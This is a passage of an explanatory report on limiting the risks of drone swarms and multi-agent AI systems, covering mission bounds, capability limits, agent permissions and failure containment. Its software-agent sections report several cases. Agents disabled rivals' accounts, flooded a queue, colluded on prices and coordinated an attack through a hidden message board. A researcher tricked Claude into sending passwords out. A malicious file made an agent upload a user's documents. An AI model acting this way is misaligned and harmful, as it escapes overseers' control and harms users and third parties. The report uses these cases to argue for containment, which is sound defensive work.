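*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* adds that dependencies between agents become more complex as their number and variety increase. Eight drones form 28 possible pairs, and thirty form 435. Local rules keep the number of active links far lower, but any two drones can still collide. The point about variety suggests also requiring all drones to be the same model and run the same software version.

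#### Why more robots may be less reliable

The usual argument for large swarms is that they have spare members. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, independently of the others, and the task needs 20 of the 30 robots. If a failed robot simply drops out, the chance of losing more than ten is practically zero.

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Alan Winfield showed that a failed robot can continue to affect the rest of its swarm. They studied robots whose interactions give rise to movement as a group towards a beacon, and deliberately made some of them fail. A robot that failed completely did relatively little damage, because the others treated it as an obstacle and went round it. The worst case was a robot whose motors had stopped but whose electronics still worked. Its neighbours still treated it as a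 member of the group and tried to stay near it, which held the swarm back. They found that, with failures of this sort, the swarm's reliability fell quickly as its size increased.

The arithmetic shows why. If each of n robots has a 1% chance of becoming an anchor, the chance of at least one anchor is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for ten robots, 26% for thirty and 63% for a hundred. A larger swarm may be able to pull free of a single anchor, so these are not the chances of mission failure. They do show that extra robots bring extra faults as well as spare capacity, and which effect is stronger depends on how robots fail.

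Bjerknes and Winfield chose a task in which the group has to stay together, and they assumed the worst kind of partial failure. Such a failure would affect robots less if they searched separately. The invented search drones are somewhere in between, because one of their rules is to stay within reach of their neighbours. A drone that can hover and transmit but can't move forward would hold the nearest ones back. Capping the number of drones makes this failure less likely, but it doesn't stop a failed drone from holding others back. The rules would have to make drones ignore a neighbour that has stopped moving.

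### Limits on autonomous weapons

Military policy applies the same kinds of limit to weapons. The 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete an engagement within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Semi-autonomous weapons may engage only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive leaves the exact time and area limits to the commander.

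The 2012 edition also required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, pointed out that existing test practice had no way to do this, because nobody can search all the states such a system might reach. Limits on area and time are therefore more important, since they still apply to behaviour that the tests missed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding law on autonomous weapons. It would ban those that are unpredictable or that target people, and regulate the rest, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. The regulations would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons may be used, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians.

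The ban on unpredictable weapons covers those whose operator cannot predict the outcome of the use of force, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). A commander who sends a swarm against ten tanks in an empty desert may be unable to say which drone will hit which tank, but can say that only tanks are there to be hit. On one reading of the ban, the limits on the mission make the outcome predictable even though the swarm's behaviour is not. The ICRC might reply that few battlefields are so empty. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike.

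#### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible rules. The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Under this text, states should keep the effects within human control by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. The experts have agreed on this wording only provisionally, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version from June 2026.

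The draft does not mention the number of agents, and this omission affects its other limits. It describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons", so a swarm could count as one system. Under a limit of ten engagements per system, thirty drones would be allowed to strike ten times if they count as one system, but 300 times if each drone counts separately. An instrument meant to cover swarms would need to specify which count applies.

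On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

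States seem to disagree more about whether limits should be legally binding than about which kinds of limit to set. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the governmental experts' 2023 report already called for limits on targets, duration and scope. Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but no treaty specifically restricts the area, duration or size of an autonomous attack.

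#### Two reported tests

Limiting a swarm's mission may do little to contain the harm it causes, as a reported test in Ukraine illustrates. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. They were reportedly instructed to destroy everything they encountered near a stretch of the front at Bakhmut, and two Russian soldiers were reportedly killed. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If the account is right, the mission limited the place and the number of drones but hardly limited the targets, so the harm depended on who was there.

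A Swedish test used tighter limits on a single drone. People defined the mission and its parameters and kept a pilot on standby. The drone ranked the objects it detected, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA's Ukrainian retelling, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), dates the flight to January.

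*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company that supplied the AI, is the closest first-hand account. It describes a strike demonstration at Karlskoga in −18°C, probably the same event, although it names a different drone. It confirms that the drone prioritised targets by criteria set for the mission and that no operator took part in the pursuit. It does not mention a drawn map, so the evidence for the map comes only from press reports. None of these sources shows whether the map would have stopped the drone at its boundary. This matters because the drone was built to fly to a lost target's last known position and resume the chase, and a moving target can lead it out of the permitted area.

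### When conditions or uses drift

Evidence that a swarm is safe applies only within its mission bound. If a fraction q of flights takes place outside it, the average risk per flight is

risk = (1 − q) × risk inside + q × risk outside

Suppose the chance of an injury on each flight is 1 in 100,000 inside the bound and 1 in 100 outside it. If 1% of flights stray outside, the average chance per flight is about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the figure on which the approval was based. About 90% of that risk comes from the flights outside the bound, which nobody tested for.

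Conditions can change without anyone deciding to change them, as when the wind rises, the light fades or walkers arrive. Sometimes the swarm's perception gets worse even though its program has not changed. Scaleout warns that arctic conditions, camouflage or new kinds of target will degrade a fixed detection model, because the model reflects its training data. It proposes sending updated models to the drones, even to entire swarms. This may restore accuracy, but it also changes every member at once, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Ilachinski argues that a system that learns needs periodic retesting and recertification, on a schedule that depends on its history and experience.

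Users stretch the task in small steps, each of which seems reasonable. A team that gets good results with 30 drones tries 33, then 36. After ten increases of 10% it is flying 78, more than twice the approved size, though no one proposed that increase as a single step. Success also encourages new uses. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy, who thinks Ukraine should relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting, is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. The draft UN rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters would not prevent this, because people make the changes.

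The pressure to exceed a limit is often strongest when the limit matters most. People go missing in fog and storms, and a coordinator with a freezing casualty and thirty grounded drones has a good reason to ignore a wind limit. Doing so may even be justified if the risk to the volunteers is small and the casualty will otherwise die. It is better to settle beforehand who may make this decision, and on what grounds, than to leave it to whoever is holding the controller. An expiry date on the mission's permission also helps, because someone then has to renew it and compare the current mission with the one originally approved.

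### A mission bound for the search

For the thirty invented search drones, the mission bound could read as follows.

| Limit | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Find one missing person and send the coordinator a position and a photograph. Do not follow anyone or carry anything |
| Place | A polygon enclosing 4 square kilometres of farmland, between 30 and 60 metres above the ground, excluding the road and the farmyards |
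| Duration | One mission of at most 15 minutes, in daylight. Permission expires at sunset the same day |
| Weather and terrain | Gusts below 8 metres per second at flight height, no rain or fog, and no hill or wood that blocks radio contact between neighbours |
| People | The missing person, up to 12 briefed volunteers and the five farm residents |
| Number | Between 21 and 30 drones of one model with the same software and settings |

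The minimum of 21 drones depends on the size of the search area and the time allowed. Suppose each drone searches at 8 metres per second and its camera covers a strip 40 metres wide. In 15 minutes it covers 0.29 square kilometres, or 0.19 if a third of that overlaps ground that others have searched. Covering 4 square kilometres then takes 21 drones. A swarm of 30 can lose nine and still finish, provided that the failed drones do not hold the others back. The maximum of 30 is safe only if the team has tested 30 drones in an area of this size, so a smaller area would need a smaller swarm or a new test.

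The limit on population density is the easiest to break by accident. Eighteen people in 4 square kilometres is a density of 4.5 per square kilometre, just within SORA's lowest band. If fifty neighbours come to help, the density rises to 17 and the ground risk class goes from 2 to 3. The coordinator then has to keep the newcomers out of the polygon or ground the drones, and on some days the neighbours will be more useful than the swarm.

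None of these limits makes a crash less severe. A 2-kilogram drone that falls on a briefed volunteer, inside the polygon and within the 15 minutes, hits as hard as it would without the limits.

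## Limiting what each agent can do

A capability bound restricts the drone itself, including what it can sense and which other machines it can contact by radio. The bound applies wherever the drone goes, so it still protects a person the drone reaches by mistake.

### Why a physical limit is stronger than an instruction

An instruction works only if the robot's software applies it correctly in every situation. If the software tells each search drone to stay below 8 metres per second, a drone can still exceed that speed because of a bug, a false speed reading or a competing rule, such as one that keeps it near its neighbours. If the motors and propellers cannot drive the drone any faster, the limit holds whatever the software computes or the other drones do. Batteries, sensors and radios set limits in the same way. For example, a drone cannot keep flying once its battery is empty or record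 a conversation without a microphone.

The strength of a bound depends on where the engineer puts it. A speed cap in the flight controller, the low-level software that runs the motors, is safer than a rule in the swarming software, but one faulty update could remove it from all thirty drones. Using small motors to limit speed avoids this risk, because an update can't make a motor bigger. Physical limits can still fail if someone fits a bigger battery, or if wind or gravity moves a drone faster than its motors can.

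### From capabilities to possible behaviours

Limiting each robot also limits what the group can do. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, set out this link formally. They describe a robot's capability model as

C = ⟨S, M, A⟩

where S stands for its sensors, M for its memory and computing power, and A for its actuators, the parts that move it or act on its surroundings. A controller is a program that turns sensor readings into actions, and U(C) is the set of all controllers that a robot with these capabilities could run. In an environment E, each controller leads to some group behaviour:

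Φ : U(C) × E → B

B is the set of behaviours the swarm can show. The robots' capabilities and the environment, E, together determine this set, even if nobody knows what is in it. Changing the program can switch the swarm between behaviours in the set but cannot produce one outside it. The notation has no separate term for the robots' starting positions, so E has to include them, because they can determine whether a group gathers or jams.

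To find out what B contains, Mattson and Brown simulated the one-bit robots of Gauci and colleagues, whose controller consists of four wheel speeds. They then added a second one-bit sensor at an angle to the first. The new controller consists of eight wheel speeds, two for each combination of readings, plus the angle. In each run, 24 identical robots moved for 1,200 time steps in a walled square 50 body lengths wide.

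They explored the controllers by novelty search, a form of simulated evolution that rewards a controller for producing something new instead of for doing a task well. The score of a behaviour b is

novelty(b) = average distance from b to its k nearest neighbours among the behaviours already found

To measure that distance, Mattson and Brown turned the end of each run into a small picture of the robots' paths, and a neural network reduced each picture to five numbers. A person sorted some of the pictures into classes to train the network to place behaviours far apart when they look different to people. Each search ran for 100 generations of 100 controllers. A clustering program then picked out 12 representative behaviours for the one-sensor robots and 16 for the two-sensor robots, though many were duplicates.

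The one-sensor robots showed six behaviours: chasing one another round a ring, gathering, dispersing, milling, following the walls, and moving at random. With the second sensor, all six were still possible and two more appeared. One was a nested cycle, in which an outer ring of robots encloses an inner one. The other was a concave path, a closed loop with a dent in it.

The original six had to survive, because a two-sensor robot can ignore its second sensor. The controller [a, b, c, d] for one sensor becomes [a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d, θ] for two, where θ is the angle, and the robot moves exactly as before. In general, if the stronger robot can run every controller that the weaker one can, then

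U(C₁) ⊆ U(C₂), and therefore B₁ ⊆ B₂

in the same environment. Adding a capability cannot shrink the set of possible behaviours, and removing one cannot enlarge it. This is a strong argument for capability bounds, because it holds even for behaviours that nobody has thought of. It does require that nothing else about the robot changes. Taking a heavy sensor off a drone makes the drone lighter, so it may accelerate faster than before unless the engineer limits its motors as well.

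The search gives much weaker assurance than the argument. Random sampling produced the concave path once in 160 tries, and Mattson and Brown's method missed it. Their search found an average of 6.1 of the eight known two-sensor behaviours, compared with 5.1 for an earlier method that used hand-made measurements. They acknowledge that other behaviours probably exist. Their simulation had no noise or friction between the robots and the floor, and the sensors could detect another robot at any distance.

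Simple robots are easier to check as well as less capable, because each added capability makes the search harder. If each wheel speed can take 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, one-sensor robots have 21⁴ = 194,481 possible controllers. Two-sensor robots have 21⁸, or about 38 billion, before counting the angle. A search of 10,000 controllers covers about 5% of the first set and less than a millionth of the second.

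How well a capability bound works depends on the environment as much as on the robot. A swarm tested only in open fields cannot show wall-following, but it may start to follow walls once it is deployed near them. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares a cleaning robot in an apartment with one in a park, where weather, seasons and uneven ground create more ways to fail. A bound that is adequate indoors may therefore be far too loose outdoors.

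### A slower search drone with a smaller battery

Some outcomes can be ruled out without any search, using only mass, speed and battery life. Suppose the team cuts the top speed of its 2-kilogram search drones from 15 to 8 metres per second. The energy of an impact is half the mass times the square of the speed:

½ × 2 × 15² = 225 joules
½ × 2 × 8² = 64 joules

For comparison, a 2-kilogram weight lands with 225 joules of energy after falling 11.5 metres, and with 64 joules after falling 3.3 metres.

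If the team also halves the battery life to 10 minutes, a runaway drone cannot get as far. Its greatest distance from the launch point is its speed times its flying time, and the area it could reach is a circle with that radius.

| | 15 m/s, 20 minutes | 8 m/s, 20 minutes | 8 m/s, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact energy in level flight | 225 J | 64 J | 64 J |
| Greatest distance | 18 km | 9.6 km | 4.8 km |
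| Area within reach | 1,018 km² | 290 km² | 72 km² |
| Ground searched per flight, in a strip 40 m wide | 0.72 km² | 0.38 km² | 0.19 km² |

The area within reach shrinks by a factor of about 14, while the area searched per flight shrinks by a factor of only 3.75. This is because the area within reach grows with the square of the distance flown, while the area searched grows in proportion to that distance.

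But searching the same land now takes 3.75 times as many flights. If every flight has the same chance of ending in a crash, the expected impact energy for the whole search barely changes, because 3.75 flights at 64 joules each come to 240 joules, compared with 225 for one flight of the faster drone. If every minute in the air has the same chance instead, the figure is about 120 joules, because the slow drones fly for 37.5 minutes in total instead of 20. The cuts are still worthwhile if several light blows do less harm than one heavy blow, which is likely for people but not certain.

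The calculation assumes that drones fly level, straight and at top speed until the battery runs out, that there is no wind, and that halving the battery halves the flying time without changing the weight. In practice, a smaller battery would make the drone a little lighter, so it would hit less hard and fly longer. A steady wind of 5 metres per second would shift the slower drone's circle 3 kilometres downwind in ten minutes. The area would still be 72 square kilometres, but the farthest point would be 7.8 kilometres away.

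Gravity is a more serious omission. A 2 kg drone that loses power 30 metres up gains 2 × 9.81 × 30 ≈ 589 joules as it falls, ignoring air resistance. That is more than twice the energy of a level impact at the old top speed. The speed limit therefore protects people hit by a working drone much better than people hit by a falling one.

The new limits also have to fit the mission bound. The speed cap does not reduce the search's coverage, because the drones are already planned to fly at 8 metres per second, but the ten-minute battery does. Allowing for a one-third overlap, each drone covers about 0.13 square kilometres in that time and thirty cover 3.84, just short of the 4 they need. Two more drones would cover the rest but exceed the tested maximum of thirty. A 15-minute battery would match the length of the mission and leave 163 square kilometres within reach, which may be a better compromise.

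The weather limit also needs changing, because it permits gusts of almost 8 metres per second. A drone limited to the capped speed could hardly make headway against them and might drift out of the polygon. However, the cap brings the drones below 10 metres per second, the speed for which Phillips and colleagues chose the four-second window of their collision check.

### Harmless machines that do harm together

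Limiting each robot does not guarantee that the group is safe, because the number that can reach one place at once matters as much as the energy of each. Four of the slower drones striking the same person deliver a total of 256 joules, more than a single original drone would, and all thirty carry 1,920.

Robots can also do harm without hitting anyone. In a hypothetical cloakroom, each robot is 40 centimetres wide and light enough for a guest to push aside, but three side by side block a doorway 1.2 metres wide. In an evacuation, the people at the front may have no room to push the robots back, and others may be pressing from behind. Slowing the robots would make this worse, because a robot held to 0.25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to clear 5 metres of corridor, twice as long as one moving at 0.5. An independently enforced limit on how many robots may be near the exit addresses the problem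 directly.

Software agents provide experimental evidence of the same effect. In an experiment described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs in a queue with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. A single request does no damage, and each agent had an understandable reason to make more.

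Identical agents are especially prone to making the same choices. When 30 agents based on the same model started building a game at once, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Australia's Gradient Institute lists six ways that groups of agents fail, including "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses. A swarm of identical drones has the same problem, because whatever attracts one drone may attract them all.

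Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can lack safety properties that its members have. In one of the cases behind this conclusion, an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, hackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Testing the agents one at a time would not have shown that the tasks together amounted to espionage.

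### When weaker sensing or radio makes things worse

Removing a sensor cannot make new behaviours possible, but it can move the swarm from a good behaviour to a bad one that was already possible. A controller written for two sensors may behave quite differently without one of them, and the swarm may then jam in a way that the missing sensor had prevented.

Radio range is a good example. Thirty drones spread over 4 square kilometres have a density of 7.5 per square kilometre. Ignoring the edges of the area, the average number of neighbours within range is roughly

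density × π × range²

which is about six at a range of 500 metres and about one at 200 metres. Suppose the engineer shortens the range to 200 metres so that a hijacked drone can influence fewer others. If the rules make each drone keep about six neighbours within reach, the swarm has to squeeze into 0.64 square kilometres instead of 4. The weaker radio has made the drones crowd together, and the higher density may carry them over a threshold that they never approached before.

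A team might also halve the camera's resolution to protect the privacy of the farm residents. But to see a person in the same detail, the drones must then fly at half the height, which halves the width of the strip they search and brings them closer to the people below.

Limiting a robot's speed, weight and payload is usually safer than limiting its sensing or communication, because it reduces the damage a mistake can do without making mistakes more likely. The exception is a limit so strict that the robot can no longer get out of the way or hold its position. After setting any of these limits, the team needs to adjust the swarm's controller to them and test the swarm again.

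### Permissions for software agents

A software agent here is a language model that can run commands and use other programs. It has no motors or battery to limit it, but the people who deploy it decide which systems it can use and how much it can use them.

| Limit on a robot | Counterpart for a software agent | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and tools | Permission to write, delete, run programs or pay | Available actions |
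| Range | Network access | Systems within reach |
| Battery | A budget of money, running time or text generated | Total activity |
| Top speed | A maximum number of requests per minute | How fast damage builds up |
| Radio | Shared files, databases and message boards | Interaction between agents |

Written instructions are no more dependable for software agents than for drones. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe what they and fellow engineers at Microsoft learned from a year of running an agent with access to live cloud services. They assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either by mistake or because it reads text planted by an attacker. No prompt can guarantee that it won't, and the agent may be able to bypass any control it can inspect or change. The engineers therefore put controls in the surrounding system,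 where the agent can't reach them.

A test reported in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* supports this approach. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude, the company's AI model, a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Keeping the password file out of Claude's reach and blocking outgoing connections would have prevented the theft whatever the model did.

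Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker substitute for limiting what an agent can do. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. When the company put the agent in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, requests fell by 84%.

#### Permissions and network access

The usual rule, which Microsoft gives in guidance from October 2026, is that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires. Permissions can be quite fine-grained. One Anthropic product lets users share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. An agent that summarises invoices needs only read access.

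In another of Anthropic's experiments, excessive permissions let agents interfere with one another's work. Researchers gave three agents broad administrative rights on a shared machine and told them to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages, without telling them about one another. The agents shut down one another's programs, and some locked the others out by disabling their accounts. Newer models behaved better, and 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But an agent without authority over the others' accounts could not have locked them out in any run, however it interpreted the conflict. Removing that authority may also prevent an agent from installing software it needs, so the permissions have to distinguish between installing software and disabling accounts.

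Network access needs the same care, because permission to contact a website includes everything the agent can do there. One Anthropic product needed access to the company's own servers to work, so its network filter allowed that traffic. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter let the files through because it checked only their destination. Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting the capabilities available there, and checks both a request's destination and the account it belongs to.

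#### A thousand agents and a proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents working under unusually tight limits wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had a command line and a file editor in its own sandbox, with no internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed requests to the language model, a shared code store and a shared database. A separate program checked every command and file edit before it was carried out.

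One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999, so the team was not quite a swarm. The members still had to organise much of the work among themselves, using the database to claim tasks, share notes and record results. The limits did not stop them from finishing a very hard task. But proof writing suits such limits unusually well, because an agent can do it without looking anything up online. The agents also began with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 results from an earlier proof. A team investigating a current event would lose far more without the internet.

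Giving each agent a separate sandbox on its own small machine also prevented accidental failures, because one agent's heavy calculation could not use up the resources the others needed. When earlier teams of 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

#### Spending limits and channels

A budget limits an agent's total activity. The earlier proof, from September, had taken about 6 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model generates. The November team of 1,000 agents used a third as many, about 2 billion, or 2 million per agent on average. Suppose each agent had a cap of 4 million, to allow for uneven work. The whole team could then use 4 billion, twice what it needed, so a cap on each agent has to come with a cap on the team. Likewise, 1,000 agents that may each spend $50 can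 together spend $50,000 on the same mistake.

A total budget does not prevent a sudden burst of activity. Limiting each program in the queue experiment to one request a minute, instead of 30 a second, would have cut its traffic by a factor of 1,800. The limit would not have given the agents a way to agree on whose turn it was. Anthropic suggests a shared forum for this, and in this case an extra channel between agents might reduce the harm.

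Communication channels can also spread harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on another company. The task should therefore determine the number and type of channels. Agents that search separate files may need only a place to deliver their results, but agents that edit the same program need to know what the others are changing. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

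Agents can continue to coordinate after a communication channel is closed. In a simulated market, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic's researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that safety will depend on the world that agents share, and the price list is a small example. Updating it less often would slow the matching but also make it harder for customers to find the cheapest seller.

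## Limiting what a failure can cost

The swarm may still go wrong even with limits on the mission and on each drone, so other bounds are meant to limit the harm a failure can do. They include a safe state for each drone to enter, flight over empty ground or water, separation between groups of drones, actions that people can undo, and a command that stops the whole swarm.

### The drones that fell at Vivid Sydney

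On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were forming a double helix above Cockle Bay for the Vivid Sydney festival when some drifted out of formation. Eighty-nine came down, 83 in the water and six on the boardwalk, according to DroneXL (2026). Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that the six landed on boardwalks and a bridge. No injuries were reported, and the organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

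The operator, Skymagic, said in SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* that the radio environment changed after take-off and made the drones' position readings less accurate, so some began an automatic landing. Others ran into the geofence, switched off their motors and dropped into the water. Skymagic said that tests, rehearsals and pre-flight checks had not revealed the problem. The pilots then held the remaining drones in place and brought the unaffected ones back, according to Boing Boing's *Vivid Sydney's drone show became a drone rainstorm*.

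The exclusion zone, an area around the show closed to the public, probably prevented injuries. Skymagic and the festival said no drone came down outside it, but a witness quoted in GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour* said drones smashed onto the marina within metres of people. Both accounts can be true, because someone at the edge of the zone may be only metres from a drone that lands just inside it.

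So far, only the operator has given an account of the cause. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2026), lists its report as pending and expects to finish in the last quarter of the year. DroneXL doubts that the interference was unforeseeable, because a city harbour is full of phones, marine radios and public Wi-Fi.

People disagree about whether a show like this is a swarm. Vega and Nowzari observe that engineers tend to call any successful coordination a swarm, while biologists look at the process behind it and would reject the label. On the stricter view, the Sydney failure is evidence of what can happen when many identical machines depend on the same signal, as the members of a true swarm often do, but it is not evidence about emergent behaviour.

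### One fault, many losses

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several machines. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 0.001 chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others. Now suppose instead that the drones never fail separately, but a shared fault has a 0.001 chance of bringing them all down during a flight. The expected loss in both cases is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 drone.

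| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per flight | 1 drone | 1 drone |
| Chance of losing at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

An operator whose drones fail independently loses one or two on most flights and can budget for them. With the shared fault, the operator has a 61% chance of flying 500 shows without losing any, and couldn't estimate from that record how large the eventual loss would be.

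Real fleets have both independent and shared faults. Reliability engineers often describe the mixture with a factor β, the share of each machine's failure probability that comes from a common cause. If β is 5% in this example, the shared fault has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. Independent faults would practically never bring down all 1,000 drones, so the shared fault accounts for nearly all the risk of losing the whole fleet.

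The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* describes an earlier Australian accident in which wind was the common cause of the losses. In July 2023, a light-show operator launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. All 500 had the same published wind limit of 8 metres per second, and they met winds of up to 18.5. Spare drones of the same model would not have helped, because they would have been in the same wind.

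### Separate groups

An operator can reduce the worst case by dividing the drones into compartments, which are groups that cannot pass failures to one another. Suppose the 1,000 drones fly as ten groups of 100, each with its own radio channel and ground station, and each group has an independent 0.001 chance of a fault that brings it down. The expected loss is still one drone. The chance of losing at least one group rises to about 1%, but the loss would almost always be limited to 100 drones, because the chance of losing two or more groups is only about 1 in 22,000.

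Dividing a swarm into groups limits a failure only if the groups do not share its cause. Using ten separate radio channels, for example, does not protect the swarm from a gale or from a software error in every drone. The separation may also be less complete than planned, as it was for the OpenAI agents that coordinated through a hidden message board in July 2026.

Separating a real swarm is harder than separating a light show, because its members react to others nearby. Suppose the invented search team divides its thirty drones into three groups on a square of farmland 2 kilometres wide. If the drones react to one another at up to 500 metres, keeping the groups apart would take two gaps of that width, leaving half the land unsearched. The team could instead program the drones to ignore other groups, but then drones from different groups could collide. Flying the groups one after another avoids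 both problems, but the search takes 45 minutes instead of 15. Each group of ten would also be smaller than the mission bound's minimum of 21, so the team would have to test that size before using it.

### When a safe state is unsafe

A drone has several possible safe states, and each depends on something that the failure may have taken away.

| Response | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
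| Hover | Enough power, and an accurate position | In strong wind, or on a low battery |
| Return to launch | An accurate position and a clear route | When many drones return at once |
| Land directly below | Enough power, and clear ground or water | Above people, roads or boats |
| Switch off the motors | Almost nothing | Whenever someone is underneath |

The Melbourne accident shows the first two problems. The pilot ordered the swarm to hover, and the order reached every drone that was still connected. The motors could not both hold position against the wind and keep the drones in the air, so most of the drones descended into the harbour while still in hover mode. Ordering them all back to the launch point would probably have caused many collisions, because they had no sensors for avoiding one another.

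Switching off the motors is the most dependable response, but it also causes the hardest impact. A 2-kilogram search drone that falls from 30 metres hits the ground with 589 joules of energy, compared with 1 joule if it descends under power at 1 metre per second. The powered descent takes 30 seconds, so the drone needs to keep enough charge in reserve for it. A shutdown can still be the better choice if the drone is heading out of the permitted area towards a crowd. In Melbourne, the crew shut down a drone that had flown away.

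Whichever response the drone uses, much of the safety comes from the ground being mostly empty. Suppose a falling drone endangers anyone within 1 metre of where it lands. With 18 people scattered at random over the 4 square kilometres of the search, the chance that it endangers someone is about 1 in 70,000. If thirty drones fall, the chance that at least one endangers someone is about 1 in 2,400. But search drones fly towards people, so they may well be above someone when they fail, and the true chance could be much higher.

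Flying over water keeps drones away from pedestrians, but falling into it can ruin an otherwise working drone. Divers in Melbourne recovered 236 of the drones and left 191 in the harbour, each with a lithium battery. The water below must also be clear of boats, and the Melbourne operator had arranged for patrol vessels to keep them out.

An exclusion zone has to be large enough for the conditions in which drones fail. The Melbourne operator's rules required 70 metres for a show at the maximum permitted height, but the pilot left only 47 to 54 metres to a public jetty. The ATSB calculated that a wind of twice the limit would have required more than 100 metres. The original calculation was based on wind within the drones' limit, so the wind that disabled the drones also made the zone too small.

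A more capable drone could choose where to land. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that an autonomous aircraft must identify possible sites, compare their risks and fly safely to the best one, which may not be the nearest. If thirty drones in a swarm run the same program and see the same fields, they may all choose the same field and collide above it. To avoid this, they would need to reserve separate landing places before take-off, while their radios still work.

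### Stop commands

A stop command lets an operator put the whole swarm into a safe state if the operator notices the trouble in time. In Melbourne, the drones reached their wind limit ten seconds after the launch command. The ground computer displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm, and the pilots did not know the display existed. The pilot first tried to stop the swarm 88 seconds after launch, but he had not selected any drones to receive the command. He succeeded five seconds later, when more than half of the drones were already showing errors.

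The command also has to reach everyone. If each of thirty drones has a 99% chance of receiving a message, the chance that all of them receive it is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

and for 500 drones it is below 1%. A partial stop can be worse than none, because hovering drones can hold back those that missed the command, as the robots with dead motors did in Bjerknes and Winfield's study. Repeating the message helps if losses are independent, but not if something blocks the radio. The team could reverse the arrangement, so that each drone flies only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. A blocked radio then stops the drones instead of leaving them out of control. It may also stop all of them at once, and the radio becomes a common cause of failure.

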